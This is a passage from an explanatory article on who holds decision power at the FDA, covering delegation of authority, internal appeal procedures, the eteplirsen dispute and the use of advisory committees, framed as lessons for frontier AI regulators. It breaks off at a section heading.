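# Who can overrule scientific reviewers at the FDA, and what this implies for frontier AI regulators

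## Who holds the power to decide at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell drugs, vaccines and many medical devices in the United States. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and its head, the commissioner, works under the health secretary, who sits in the President's cabinet. Both are political appointees, chosen by the administration in office. The people who read the trial data are mostly career civil servants several levels down. The directors of the FDA's centers, its main operating divisions, rank between these reviewers and the commissioner. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines and other biological products.

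Congress gave the formal power to approve drugs to the secretary of health and human services. The secretary delegates it to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it to officials further down. An official who delegates the power can generally still use it. The scientists who review a product have none of this power, although their recommendation usually stands. Any regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) that relies on technical staff will also have to settle who holds the power to decide, and the FDA has decades of experience with one arrangement.

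### From application to signed letter

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA an application with its trial results, its manufacturing details and its proposed label. FDA staff first check whether the application is complete enough to file. Then a team reviews it. Physicians study the clinical trials, statisticians check the company's analyses, pharmacologists look at dosing and at toxicity in animals, and chemists examine how the company makes the drug. The reviewers recommend for or against approval. Their written reviews go into the administrative file, the official record of the decision, which also holds dissents and the decision-maker's reasons. For some products the FDA convenes an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses the agency's questions and votes in public.

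The process ends when an official signs a letter. Under the FDA's drug regulations (govinfo, 2018), this is either an approval or a "complete response letter", which declines approval and tells the company what is wrong. The company can then do more work and try again. In a 2011 staff comment published by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an anonymous CBER scientist recalled a product that the review team opposed "despite a lot of public outcry". The FDA licensed it only after more data led the team to change its recommendation. This is one person's recollection, but it describes the ordinary path well, since new evidence resolved the scientists' objection and no superior had to overrule them.

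A complete response letter is not a formal refusal. Before the FDA can issue an order refusing approval, the statute requires it to notify the company and offer a hearing. In CBER, the FDA has delegated the power to issue that notice to the director and deputy director (FDA, 2012). The statute lets a company challenge an order in court but does not mention the letter.

### How the power comes down from the secretary

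The drug approval section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (reproduced on govinfo) gives the decision to "the Secretary," who determines whether a drug meets the standard and issues the order. The clauses on granting and refusing approval don't mention the commissioner or the review team.

No secretary could do this work personally, so the department relies on delegation, a written transfer of legal power to a lower official. *Delegations of Authority to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs* (2023), number 1410.10 in the FDA's Staff Manual Guides, transfers the secretary's functions under the food and drug statute and the law on biological products to the commissioner, who may delegate most of them further. The secretary keeps the power to approve certain regulations, including those that "present highly significant public issues", but there is no similar reservation for decisions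 on individual products. The one exception is the power to immediately suspend approval of a marketed drug that poses an imminent hazard to public health, which cannot be delegated and belongs only to the secretary or acting secretary.

The next level of delegation is in Staff Manual Guide 1410.21, FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2025). Its opening paragraph states that the commissioner "may continue to exercise all delegated authority" in the guides, which settles most arguments about whether a commissioner may step into a product decision. The guide also authorizes seven other officials, including the principal deputy commissioner, the chief scientist and the chief of staff, to perform every function that the commissioner can delegate, so its wording would allow a chief of staff to sign a drug approval.

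This follows from the FDA's general policy on delegation. *Policy and Procedures Governing Regulatory and Administrative Delegations of Authority (DOAs)* (2011) states that passing power down "does not divest that authority from the delegating official". According to the policy, the FDA delegates so that decisions sit with staff who can make them quickly, cheaply and well. The seven criteria for a proper redelegation include legality, need, economy and service to the agency's clients, but not protecting scientific judgment from superiors. A division director's power to sign is therefore best read as a division of labor, and nothing in these documents makes it a protection against being overruled.

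It is less clear whether the secretary also keeps the power to decide on a single product. The general rule on delegation suggests so. But the 1988 law that gave the FDA a basis in statute reads, as reproduced by OpenJurist, "The Secretary, through the Commissioner, shall be responsible for executing this chapter". "Through the Commissioner" could mean that the secretary usually acts through the commissioner or that the secretary must do so. A federal judge expressed doubts about the secretary's power in the litigation over Plan B, an emergency contraceptive.

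For most of the agency's history, secretaries in practice gave commissioners nearly complete authority over FDA matters (Gordon, 2003, *The Delicate Dance of Immersion and Insulation*). Alexander Schmidt, commissioner from 1973 to 1976, said he had promised his secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to run the agency well and spare him and the White House any surprises, and in return they would leave him alone. No law enforces such a bargain. The secretary appointed the commissioner until 1988. Since then the President has done so with the Senate's consent, and the President can remove the commissioner at will.

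The HHS secretary can take back authority delegated to the FDA by memorandum. Sidley's *FDA Autonomy in the Biden Administration*, a law firm's briefing from January 2021, describes an example. In September 2020, Secretary Alex Azar reserved for himself the power to sign any rule that would normally require public notice and comment. That December, the FDA announced the fees that makers of nonprescription drugs would owe under a new law. HHS objected that its leadership had learned of the notice from the media. The department's lawyers concluded that the notice counted as a rule, that only the secretary could issue it, and that it had to be withdrawn. Because their objection was to who had signed the notice, HHS did not need to dispute how the FDA had calculated the fees.

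### Acting officials

A power attached to a post passes to whoever fills the post. Under the 2025 guide, an acting official may use all of that power unless the appointment document restricts it or the law forbids it. So an acting commissioner normally has a commissioner's full powers without Senate confirmation.

The rule has applied to several senior posts lately. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, an attorney who had been the agency's top food official, became acting commissioner. On 30 November the administration named Sara Brenner, a former principal deputy commissioner, to replace Diamantas, also on an acting basis. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that acting agency heads can typically serve 210 days and that a succession of them could run the FDA for the rest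 of the presidential term. CDER and CBER also had acting heads until 8 September, when HHS gave Michael Davis and Karim Mikhail the permanent posts, according to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026). So for a time, temporary appointees held the commissioner's office and led both centers at once, with the power to sign whatever a permanent official could.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has announced that Jeff Vacirca will join the FDA early in 2027 as deputy commissioner for drugs, as reported in Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). The 2025 guide does not list this position. FDA policy requires authority to be delegated in writing, and a deputy does not automatically share the principal's powers, so what Vacirca may sign will depend on a delegation that names the new post.

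### Who signs what

Normally, the more novel a product is, the more senior the official who signs the decision. The current rules for drugs are in FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), which Makary approved on 30 March 2026.

Only officials at the level of a review office or above can approve a new molecular entity, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before. CDER's Office of New Drugs contains eight review offices, for cancer, neuroscience and other fields. Their directors and deputies can approve any application within their field, as can the leaders of the Office of New Drugs and of CDER. Division directors, who rank below them, can approve applications for products that contain no new molecular entity, such as a new form of a known drug. They can also approve supplements, which change the terms of an existing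 approval. Officials in the Office of Generic Drugs, among others, can approve generic drugs, and a supervisor in the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality can approve certain manufacturing changes.

At every lower tier, the guide says that higher officials may still act on the same applications. In several places it says they may do so "in appropriate circumstances", which it never defines. It also forbids the listed officials to delegate their power further, so ordinary members of a review team have no signatory authority, however senior they are as scientists.

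Biological products follow a similar pattern under an older document, FDA's *Issuance and Revocation of Licenses for the Propagation or Manufacture* (2010). The director of CBER and the directors of its offices for vaccines, for blood products and for cell and gene therapies can issue licenses. So can the heads of CDER and its Office of New Drugs, since CDER reviews some biological products. For CBER's other program functions, FDA's *Redelegation of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research Director's Program Authorities* (2003) delegates authority as far down as division directors, each within their own area. The authority to issue emergency use authorizations, which permit temporary use of a product on a lower standard of evidence, remains at a higher level, with center directors, most of their deputies and the chief scientist.

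### The approval standard

Whoever signs a drug approval must apply the same legal test. The statute lists seven grounds for refusing a drug, and the secretary must approve the drug if none of them applies. Three concern safety: the company did not run adequate safety tests, the tests show the drug is unsafe or fail to show it is safe, or the secretary has too little information to tell. A fourth is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its label claims. The rest cover poor manufacturing, missing patent information and misleading labels.

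"Substantial evidence" is defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. The secretary may also accept a single adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, if the relevant science supports doing so.

The definition sets a minimum standard. A superior cannot lawfully approve a drug on testimonials, or because the President wants it. But the test is whether qualified experts *could* reach the conclusion, so a drug can meet it even if other qualified experts disagree. The statute does not quantify how safe a drug must be, and it leaves open what counts as confirmatory evidence. Suppose a drug for a fatal disease has one positive trial, one failed trial and a plausible biological mechanism. A statistician may think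 the positive result is too fragile to rely on. An office director may think it is enough, given the mechanism and the lack of other treatments. Both positions can be lawful. Congress also told the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits against risks, but added that the framework does not alter the approval criteria, so it does not settle such disagreements.

The signer's identity matters because the standard often allows two answers for the same file, and rank within the agency determines who chooses between them. If the standard allowed only one answer, a superior who departed from the reviewers would be wrong, and a court could say so.

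### What "overruled" can mean

News reports use "overruled" for several quite different events, which vary in what they leave on the record and in who can contest them.

From here on, "override" means a decision by a higher official that departs from the recommendation of lower-ranking staff. The FDA sometimes declines an advisory committee's advice, but this is not in itself an override, because the committee never had the power to decide and the review team may have agreed with the agency's leaders.

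The simplest override occurs when the official who would normally sign the decision disagrees with the reviewers. For example, an office director may read a division's recommendation against a new molecular entity, disagree, and sign the approval. FDA regulations provide for this. Under the rule on internal review, a supervisor can review any employee's decision at the request of the employee or an interested outsider, when a delegation requires it, or on the supervisor's own initiative (FindLaw, 2025). The supervisor may talk to the employee, read the administrative file, or do both. The only exception is the commissioner, whose decisions are not subject to this review (FDA, 2016). Reviewers who object to being overruled can appeal, but the appeal goes through the same hierarchy.

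A center director or the commissioner can also sign an action that the guides would ordinarily leave to a lower official. The retained powers described above make this lawful, and anyone who reads the letter can see who signed it. The superior's signature can spare a subordinate from signing a decision he or she does not believe in, but it also removes a check, since the subordinate's consent is no longer needed.

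Pressure is the hardest to trace, because it can change an outcome without anyone signing a decision that departs from the reviewers' advice. The Associated Press reports that in April 2025 Brenner, then the FDA's second-ranking official, directed vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA approved it the following month, with restrictions and follow-up requirements that it had not imposed before. An instruction to wait gives the company no order to appeal, because it neither approves nor refuses the product. Pressure can also come through the clearance process. Sidley notes that major FDA regulatory actions typically need several sign-offs from HHS and the White House budget office. An office can stall a policy by withholding its sign-off, without stating a scientific objection.

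### The layers compared

| Layer | Legal power | Usual role | Route for being reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review team | None to approve or refuse | Analyzes the data, writes reviews, recommends | Signing official decides otherwise; staff may appeal internally |
| Advisory committee | None; advice only | Discusses questions and votes in public | FDA declines the advice |
| Division and office directors | Delegated power to sign; new molecular entities start at office level | Sign most product decisions | Review by a supervisor, including at a company's request |
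| Center director | Can sign any application in the center's field, and emergency authorizations | Runs the center, settles disputes | Commissioner |
| Commissioner | Everything the secretary has delegated, even after passing it down | Sets policy, leaves most signatures to the centers | Secretary, to a disputed extent; the courts; removal by the President |
| Health secretary | Named in the statute as decision-maker; alone can suspend a drug as an imminent hazard | Leaves product decisions to the FDA | The courts; removal by the President |

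The routes in the last column work better against a refusal than against an approval. A company has sixty days to challenge an order refusing or withdrawing approval in a federal court of appeals. The drug statute provides no such appeal against an approval, so an outsider who thinks the FDA should have refused has to sue under general administrative law. Even in a company's appeal, the court must accept the secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so judges will rarely choose between a reviewer's reading of a trial and a superior's.

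The FDA itself can also reverse a refusal more easily than an approval. The secretary, or an official using the secretary's power, must revoke an earlier refusal whenever "the facts so require". To withdraw an approval against a company's wishes, the FDA has to give notice, offer a hearing and establish one of the grounds in the statute, such as new evidence that the drug is unsafe. A leader who overrides the reviewers can therefore undo a mistaken refusal fairly easily, but may face a long proceeding to withdraw a mistaken approval, with patients using the drug in the meantime.

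## How a reviewer's objection moves up the agency

Reviewers who think a superior is about to make a mistake cannot stop them from signing the decision, but they can object in writing, ask a more senior official to consider the objection, and appeal as far as the commissioner's office. Each center has its own appeal procedure, and a separate procedure covers appeals that go beyond the center. These procedures work fairly well when a middle manager has overruled the reviewers, but they offer much less when the center director has, as a 2016 dispute over a muscular dystrophy drug showed.

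### Raising a disagreement in the drug center

Under FDA's *Equal Voice* (2010), a procedure CDER last revised in August 2025, the center's staff aim for "alignment" rather than agreement. People are aligned when they agree to support a decision because the decision-maker has weighed their views, even if they recommended something else. The decision-maker must hear from every relevant discipline and share the planned decision before acting on it. An official who disagrees with a discipline must give reasons early enough for that discipline to take the matter higher.

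Staff should first try to settle a disagreement among themselves, by talking one to one, consulting another expert or going to a committee. If that fails, they can raise it informally with the next level of management. When the two sides report to different managers, managers of equal rank from each side join the discussion. The people who disagree have to present the case themselves and judge whether the issue is important enough to take to a higher level.

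A reviewer can start a formal appeal at any point by writing a dispute statement. It sets out the position they disagree with, the change they want and their reasons. It must keep to the facts, the regulations and policy, and leave out personnel matters and undocumented accusations. The reviewer signs and dates the statement and places it in the administrative file, after which nobody may alter or remove it.

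A reviewer who appeals must confirm that the appeal relies on no new information, and CDER counts a new analysis of old data as new information. This condition follows from 21 CFR 10.75, the regulation on internal review, under which a reviewing official may consider only what is already in the file and must return anything new to the original decision-maker. So if a superior raises an unexpected argument late in the process and a statistician reruns the numbers to answer it, the statistician may have to take the new analysis back to that superior.

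A formal appeal can then take one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | Dispute within one management chain | The official one level above the decision-maker, then each level up to the center director | None fixed |
| Procedure B | Dispute between disciplines in different chains | The same, after consulting managers of equal rank in the other disciplines | None fixed |
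| Procedure C | Urgent and serious dispute that A or B would probably settle too late | The center director, advised by an ad hoc panel | About 50 business days in all |

Suppose a division director plans to recommend approval and a physician in the division objects. Under Procedure A, the physician appeals to the office director, who considers the science and decides the matter in a memorandum. If the physician can't accept the result, they can appeal one level higher, and so on up to the center director. If the objector is a statistician from another office, Procedure B applies. The appeal still goes to the official above the decision-maker, but that official should also invite the views of the statisticians' managers.

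Procedure C skips the intermediate levels, but staff may use it only if the center director has not already ruled. The objector sends a package to the center's ombuds, an official who helps staff with disputes, and explains how rejecting the objection might harm the FDA's public health mission. The ombuds consults the director and has five business days to accept or refuse the request. If the ombuds accepts, the director appoints a chair within two business days, and the chair completes a panel within five. One panelist comes from a list that the objector may supply. The panel has up to 35 business days to make a recommendation, and the director then has five to decide.

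Whoever decides a formal appeal should also become the signatory authority, the official who signs the underlying decision. An office director who rejects a division's objection therefore can't leave the division director to sign the approval. Under this rule, the losing side doesn't have to sign a decision it opposes, and outsiders can see who took responsibility.

The biologics center, CBER, sets stricter deadlines. Under FDA's *Resolution of Differences in Scientific Judgement in the Review Process* (2009), each supervisor has 21 days to answer every disputed point in writing, and the objector then has a week to appeal. When an appeal reaches the center director, the ombudsman has up to 14 days to check the paperwork, and the director then has 30 days to answer. An appeal that starts with a branch chief and passes through the division and office directors could take 128 days to finish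 at the center level, even if everyone meets the deadlines.

Under rules that bind every FDA center, staff normally keep working toward a final decision on an application during an appeal. The center director can postpone the decision only if the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and a delay would not harm the public. The FDA could therefore approve a drug while an objection to it is still pending.

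### The appeal to the commissioner's office

An objector who loses before the center director has one more appeal inside the agency. Staff Manual Guide 9010.1 (FDA, 2009) sets out the process. The agency will not take the case without a written decision from the center director. Once the director has issued one, the objector has ten days to submit the case to the Office of Scientific Integrity, with a history of the dispute, an account of the possible effect on public health and the remedy sought.

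A standing review board, chaired by the chief scientist, examines the case. Its members include the ombudsmen of all the centers, but anyone from the center in dispute must step aside. The board can read the center's full record and interview the people involved. It should finish by day 60 of the appeal, and the commissioner should decide by day 90.

The board checks whether the center followed its own procedures, whether it considered all the relevant evidence, and whether the objector had a chance to be heard at every appropriate level. The process does not require anyone to decide whether the objector was right about the drug. If the center's decision meets all three conditions, it stands. If not, the chief scientist recommends returning the case to the center, and the commissioner decides whether to do so and works out any corrective action with the center director.

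The guide's statement of scope limits the commissioner's ruling on an appeal to whether the center followed its procedures, and the detailed steps match that reading. However, the section on appeals opens by saying that the commissioner "will make a final decision about the issue under dispute", which a reviewer could fairly take to mean the scientific question. The commissioner may still choose to decide the science, but the guide gives the objector no right to demand it.

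The FDA handles disputes between centers differently. If two center directors cannot agree, either may ask the commissioner for a final decision on the merits (FDA, 2014, Staff Manual Guide 9010.2). Only center directors can make that request. Drug companies can also get a ruling on the merits more easily than reviewers can, because they can seek supervisory review of a decision and take a formal refusal to court.

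### Eteplirsen and its dystrophin measurements

The hardest known test of these rules was eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Mutations in one gene leave their muscles with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contraction. Patients lose the ability to walk, and most die early of heart or respiratory failure. In 2016 the FDA had not yet approved any drug specifically for the disease.

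Eteplirsen makes cells skip exon 51, a stretch of the dystrophin gene's instructions. In roughly 13 percent of patients, this should allow the muscles to produce a shortened but partly functional dystrophin protein. The idea was plausible because a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, involves a similar shortened protein.

In *Agency Scientific Dispute*, Unger (2016) described the main trial, which enrolled 12 boys. Four received a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo. After 24 weeks the placebo group switched to the drug, and all 12 then stayed on it for years. The trial did not show a benefit on its main clinical measure, the distance a boy could walk in six minutes. After about three and a half years, the course of the boys' disease was indistinguishable from that of untreated patients outside the trial.

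That left dystrophin itself. The FDA may grant accelerated approval based on a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, and the company must run later trials to confirm that benefit. All sides accepted dystrophin as a sensible surrogate but disagreed about how much of it a patient needs to benefit.

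Sarepta measured dystrophin in two ways, which gave very different impressions. Immunohistochemistry stains a thin slice of muscle and counts the fibers that contain any dystrophin, so a fiber with a trace counts the same as a healthy one. By this method, the company reported that the share of fibers with dystrophin rose from 1.1 percent before treatment to 17.4 percent after 180 weeks. A Western blot measures the quantity of protein, and by that method the boys had on average 0.93 percent of the normal amount at 180 weeks.

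Even the full 0.93 percent couldn't be credited to the drug, because the boys might have had a little dystrophin before treatment. Only three had usable samples from that time, so Sarepta added samples from six other patients. It also compared biopsies from different muscles. With figures this close to zero, a small error in the starting level could account for much of the apparent gain.

To get a clearer answer, the FDA asked for early results from another study, in which Sarepta took biopsies from the same muscle before and after 48 weeks of treatment. Twelve patients had usable results. Their dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 percent of the normal level, depending on how the company handled readings too low to measure. Only one patient gained more than 1 percentage point. The increase was statistically significant, and both sides accepted that the study was well controlled.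 They disagreed about whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to help a patient.

### Woodcock's decision

The review team unanimously recommended against approval. The statisticians and clinical pharmacologists agreed, as did John Jenkins, who led the Office of New Drugs, and Ellis Unger, who directed the office that would ordinarily have signed the decision. On 25 April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favor came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives.

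Janet Woodcock, the director of CDER, disagreed with the reviewers. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), the review board's memorandum on the later appeal, gives the fullest account of what she did. Luciana Borio was then the acting chief scientist. Woodcock told the board that she had leaned toward approval since 2014 and had tried to persuade the reviewers to read the data more flexibly. She took them to meetings with patient groups, between six and twelve times according to Unger and another member of the team. On 4 May 2016, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews, she told them that she intended to approve the drug.

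She argued that the published research could not support a minimum dystrophin level, because earlier studies that tried to link dystrophin levels to patients' health had used unreliable methods and reached conflicting results. Based on biochemical evidence, she thought differences anywhere between zero and 10 percent of normal were likely to matter a great deal. She also argued that regulators worry too much about approving a drug that fails and too little about refusing one that works, a mistake that harms patients. Under accelerated approval, regulators accept more uncertainty at the outset, and later trials are meant to resolve it.

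Unger thought she had the burden of proof backwards. If nobody knows how much dystrophin helps, nobody has shown that a near-zero amount is reasonably likely to help. He accepted that some patients might benefit, but he thought a possibility did not meet the standard. BioPharma Dive reports that he put the necessary dystrophin level at around 10 percent of normal. He also worried that if a larger dose would produce more dystrophin, approving the smaller one could leave boys with a fatal disease on too little of the drug.

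I find it hard to see how more argument could have settled this, because the regulations do not define "reasonably likely".

 

Woodcock thought the missing threshold left room for judgment, while Unger faulted the company for failing to establish one. Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", and that without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. That may have been true, but it has no bearing on whether the drug works.

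### The appeal and its result

Woodcock completed her memorandum in favor of approval on 14 July. Unger completed his memorandum against approval two days later and appealed on 18 July. He told her that, to his knowledge, no center director had previously overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug was effective.

CDER's ombudsman, Virginia Behr, concluded that Unger could not use the center's appeal up the management chain, because his dispute was with Woodcock, who was at the top of it. The center could also have convened an ad hoc panel, but it would have advised Woodcock, who had already made up her mind, and might have added 50 business days. Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip the panel, and the case went straight to the agency's review board.

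The board reported on 8 August, well within its 60-day limit. It found that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence and that Unger had been able to present his views, which he conceded. It therefore recommended against returning the case to the center. Borio said Unger was heard partly because of his perseverance and "perhaps dint of personality", which suggests that a quieter or more junior reviewer might have more difficulty being heard.

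The rest of the memorandum was far more critical. The board called Woodcock's extensive early involvement "troubling" and feared it had discouraged scientific debate. Reviews normally start with the staff and move up, but here the director had announced her decision before the staff finished writing their reviews. When she circulated her draft reasoning in July, some reviewers saw key parts of it for the first time, and almost nobody challenged it. One team member who knew the research on dystrophin levels well told the board that he or she had held back because the decision seemed settled.

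The board also noted that its finding would leave Unger without a formal review of his scientific argument at any level. The only person who had considered it was Woodcock, who "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Borio, as acting chief scientist, added her own opinion that the data did not support accelerated approval.

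Califf ruled on 16 September, 60 days after Unger appealed, and deferred to Woodcock. In his decision, which BioPharma Dive quotes, he wrote that overruling a center director would be appropriate only if the available data "could not" support the director's decision. He considered the evidence in this case uncertain enough that the decision was a matter of "reasoned expert opinion and judgment". He found that Woodcock had not given in to pressure from patients or anyone else. The remark about Sarepta's finances troubled him, but after asking her about it he concluded that she had decided on scientific grounds.

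He gave two further reasons for not intervening. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* reports that he also thought it inappropriate for a political appointee to alter the decision.

The second reason is serious, because a commissioner who will not overrule a career center director on the science also won't do so for the White House. But Califf could have had the science examined without judging it himself, by convening the expert panel that the board had proposed. His test was also very generous, since a center director can nearly always point to some data to support a decision. Unger made much the same complaint shortly before the ruling, when he told Califf in a message quoted in BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta's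 DMD Drug* that the conclusion was "simply a judgment call by Dr. Woodcock".

### After the approval

The FDA approved eteplirsen (Exondys 51) on 19 September 2016 and published the internal memoranda, which showed that the reviewers, the office director and the acting chief scientist had all opposed the decision, and why. In his memorandum, Califf called for the retraction of a 2013 paper that had reported striking increases in dystrophin, as Retraction Watch described in *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. Woodcock and Unger agreed that the paper's findings were misleading.

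The team member who spoke to the board said that at least two reviewers had left or were leaving because of the process inside CDER and the pressure from outside. Jenkins, who was nearing retirement, told Califf that he worried about leaving the Office of New Drugs in Woodcock's hands, according to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's 'Bias' In Sarepta Case Made Jenkins Worry About Future Drug Reviews*. Califf, however, said of the two sides that November, "They're not adversaries," according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath*.

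Woodcock's case depended on later trials to settle the question. FDA's *Approval Package* (2016) required Sarepta to run a two-year randomized trial, finish it by November 2020 and report by May 2021. The trial was to compare the approved dose with a much higher one, using a standard scale of walking and movement. This addresses the reviewers' concern about the dose, but the trial has no placebo group. Better results at the higher dose would be good evidence that the drug works, but equal results could mean that both doses help or that neither does.

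In one critic's judgment, later evidence has not vindicated the approval. After the FDA had approved five dystrophin-based treatments for Duchenne, the advocacy group Public Citizen wrote that none had shown convincing clinical benefit over placebo, though patients had used most of them for several years. This judgment covers the drugs as a group, and they may still have a benefit that nobody has confirmed. But it suggests that the reviewers were right to doubt how soon the uncertainty would be resolved.

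The FDA granted all five treatments accelerated approval, and four of them came from Sarepta. Unger had warned that eteplirsen would set a precedent for approving drugs on weak surrogate evidence. The later approvals fit his prediction, but each had its own data, and the eteplirsen decision may not have caused them.

### What an objector can win against a center director

If Unger rather than Woodcock had overruled the eteplirsen reviewers, they could have appealed to Jenkins and then to Woodcock. Each would have had to consider the science and write down a decision, and either could have reversed Unger and signed the opposite result. When the center director overrules reviewers, as Woodcock did, they can appeal only on procedure. If they win, the case goes back to the same director, who can complete any skipped step and reach the same conclusion again.

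The FDA has not closed this gap. According to its change record, the agency has revised the agency-wide guide twice since 2016, in 2019 and 2021, and both changes concerned office names and contact details. In CDER, objectors are arguably worse off than before. In 2016, the board read the center's old rules as allowing an ad hoc panel even after the director had ruled, and said it might have sent the case back for one if both parties had not considered it futile. CDER replaced those rules in 2022, and objectors cannot use the current Procedure C once the director has decided.

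An objector can still gain a few things. The dispute statement stays in the file permanently, and the director has to address it in a memorandum. The board can use its report to tell the commissioner about problems that the formal findings leave out, as Borio's did. The appeal may also delay the decision. If the FDA publishes the documents, outsiders can judge the decision for themselves.

Most of this process depends on the director keeping a proper record. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (June 2026) reported that a later head of CDER had overruled career scientists without documenting the evidence for her decisions.

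### Protection against retaliation

Both sets of rules forbid retaliation. When staff express a different opinion, CDER's managers must protect them from retaliation and even the appearance of it. The agency-wide guide extends this duty to peers and leadership, and adds that staff keep their rights under federal law, including the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989.

Neither document provides a way to enforce the promise. Both exclude personnel matters from their appeal procedures, so a reviewer who receives a poor evaluation or an unwelcome transfer after objecting can't raise it there. The reviewer must file a separate complaint under employment or whistleblower law, and the documents don't explain when a scientific disagreement would qualify for protection. The team member who described the eteplirsen review to the board did so only on condition of anonymity.

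A ban on retaliation also does not help reviewers who stay silent because they expect to be ignored. Unger told the board that he and the team had seen no point in criticizing Woodcock's draft because she had already made up her mind.

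## Advisory committees and the approval of aducanumab

When FDA staff appeal a scientific decision, they argue their case inside the agency, and outsiders usually hear about it afterwards, if at all. An advisory committee meets in public, so it can air the same argument before the FDA decides. This happened in November 2020, when a committee considered aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Its members sided almost unanimously with the FDA's statisticians, who thought Biogen had not shown that the drug worked. Seven months later, the FDA approved the drug on a ground it had never put to the committee.

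### How the FDA calls and uses a committee

The division that reviews an application usually decides whether to call an advisory committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. It can call one at any stage, even after the drug is on the market, and typically does when it has questions about safety or the data. Congress left this choice to the FDA, but Public Citizen thinks the agency has abused that freedom. In its newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, the group called for a law requiring the FDA to consult committees far more often before approving new drugs.

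The FDA also picks the members and writes the questions. They include physicians, epidemiologists, statisticians and consumer representatives, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. Voting members count as temporary government employees, so federal conflict-of-interest law covers them. A member with a financial stake in the outcome cannot take part in the meeting unless the FDA grants a waiver. Before the meeting, members normally receive separate briefing documents from the company and the FDA. The company and the FDA then present their cases and answer questions, and the members discuss the evidence and vote.

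The committee has no delegated power, so the Federation of American Scientists, in *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, calls its recommendations "suggestive rather than prescriptive". This arrangement is reasonable because members see only a summary of the application, and new data may arrive after the meeting. Members also answer only the questions the FDA asks. This gives FDA staff some influence over the result, since a vote on one question may reveal little about how members would have answered another.

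### How often the FDA departs from a vote

The FDA follows most advisory committee votes. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covers votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22 percent of the 376 meetings studied, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Most of the meetings concerned new drugs and biological products, and a few concerned devices, new uses or safety.

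When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it tended to be stricter than they were about approvals and more lenient about safety. In both, it was more inclined than they were to leave things unchanged. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that 27 of the meetings dealt with safety actions such as new warnings or withdrawing a product. The FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of them, and after 12 of those it did less than the committee wanted. Zhang and colleagues counted a safety action as missing if the FDA had not taken it within a year, so some of these cases may be delays rather than refusals.

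The FDA disagreed with an advisory committee more often when its members were divided. BioWorld reported that press coverage, unmet need for the drug and members' conflicts of interest did not predict disagreement.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88 percent of the FDA's actions matched the votes. In this sample the FDA was more lenient than its advisers on approvals, approving drugs after a "no" more often than it refused them after a "yes". According to AJMC, it declined to approve 67 percent of drugs after a negative vote and approved the rest. RAPS noted that the FDA rarely called the advisers back before approving a drug they had voted against.

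The two studies cover different years and products, which may explain some of the difference. Daval and colleagues also followed the FDA's actions until November 2022, long enough for some companies to lose a vote, gather better evidence and win approval. Such an approval looks like leniency in the statistics, although the committee might also have supported the product after seeing the new evidence. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes another study, which found only six approvals after negative votes in six years.

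The larger change is that the FDA now rarely consults its advisory committees. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reported that 59 percent of the drugs approved in 2011 had gone to a committee first, compared with only 6 percent in 2021. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA's Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like 'Fiat'* reported in early 2026 that the FDA held fewer again in 2025 and went against 43 percent of its committees' recommendations that year. With so few meetings, that figure could come from three departures in seven votes, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The agency also started convening "expert panels", and critics accused it of filling them with people who already agreed with one another.

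This makes the agreement rates harder to interpret. If staff can avoid convening a committee they expect to oppose them, a high rate of agreement at the meetings they do hold is weak evidence of how much outside advice matters.

### Two identical trials with different results

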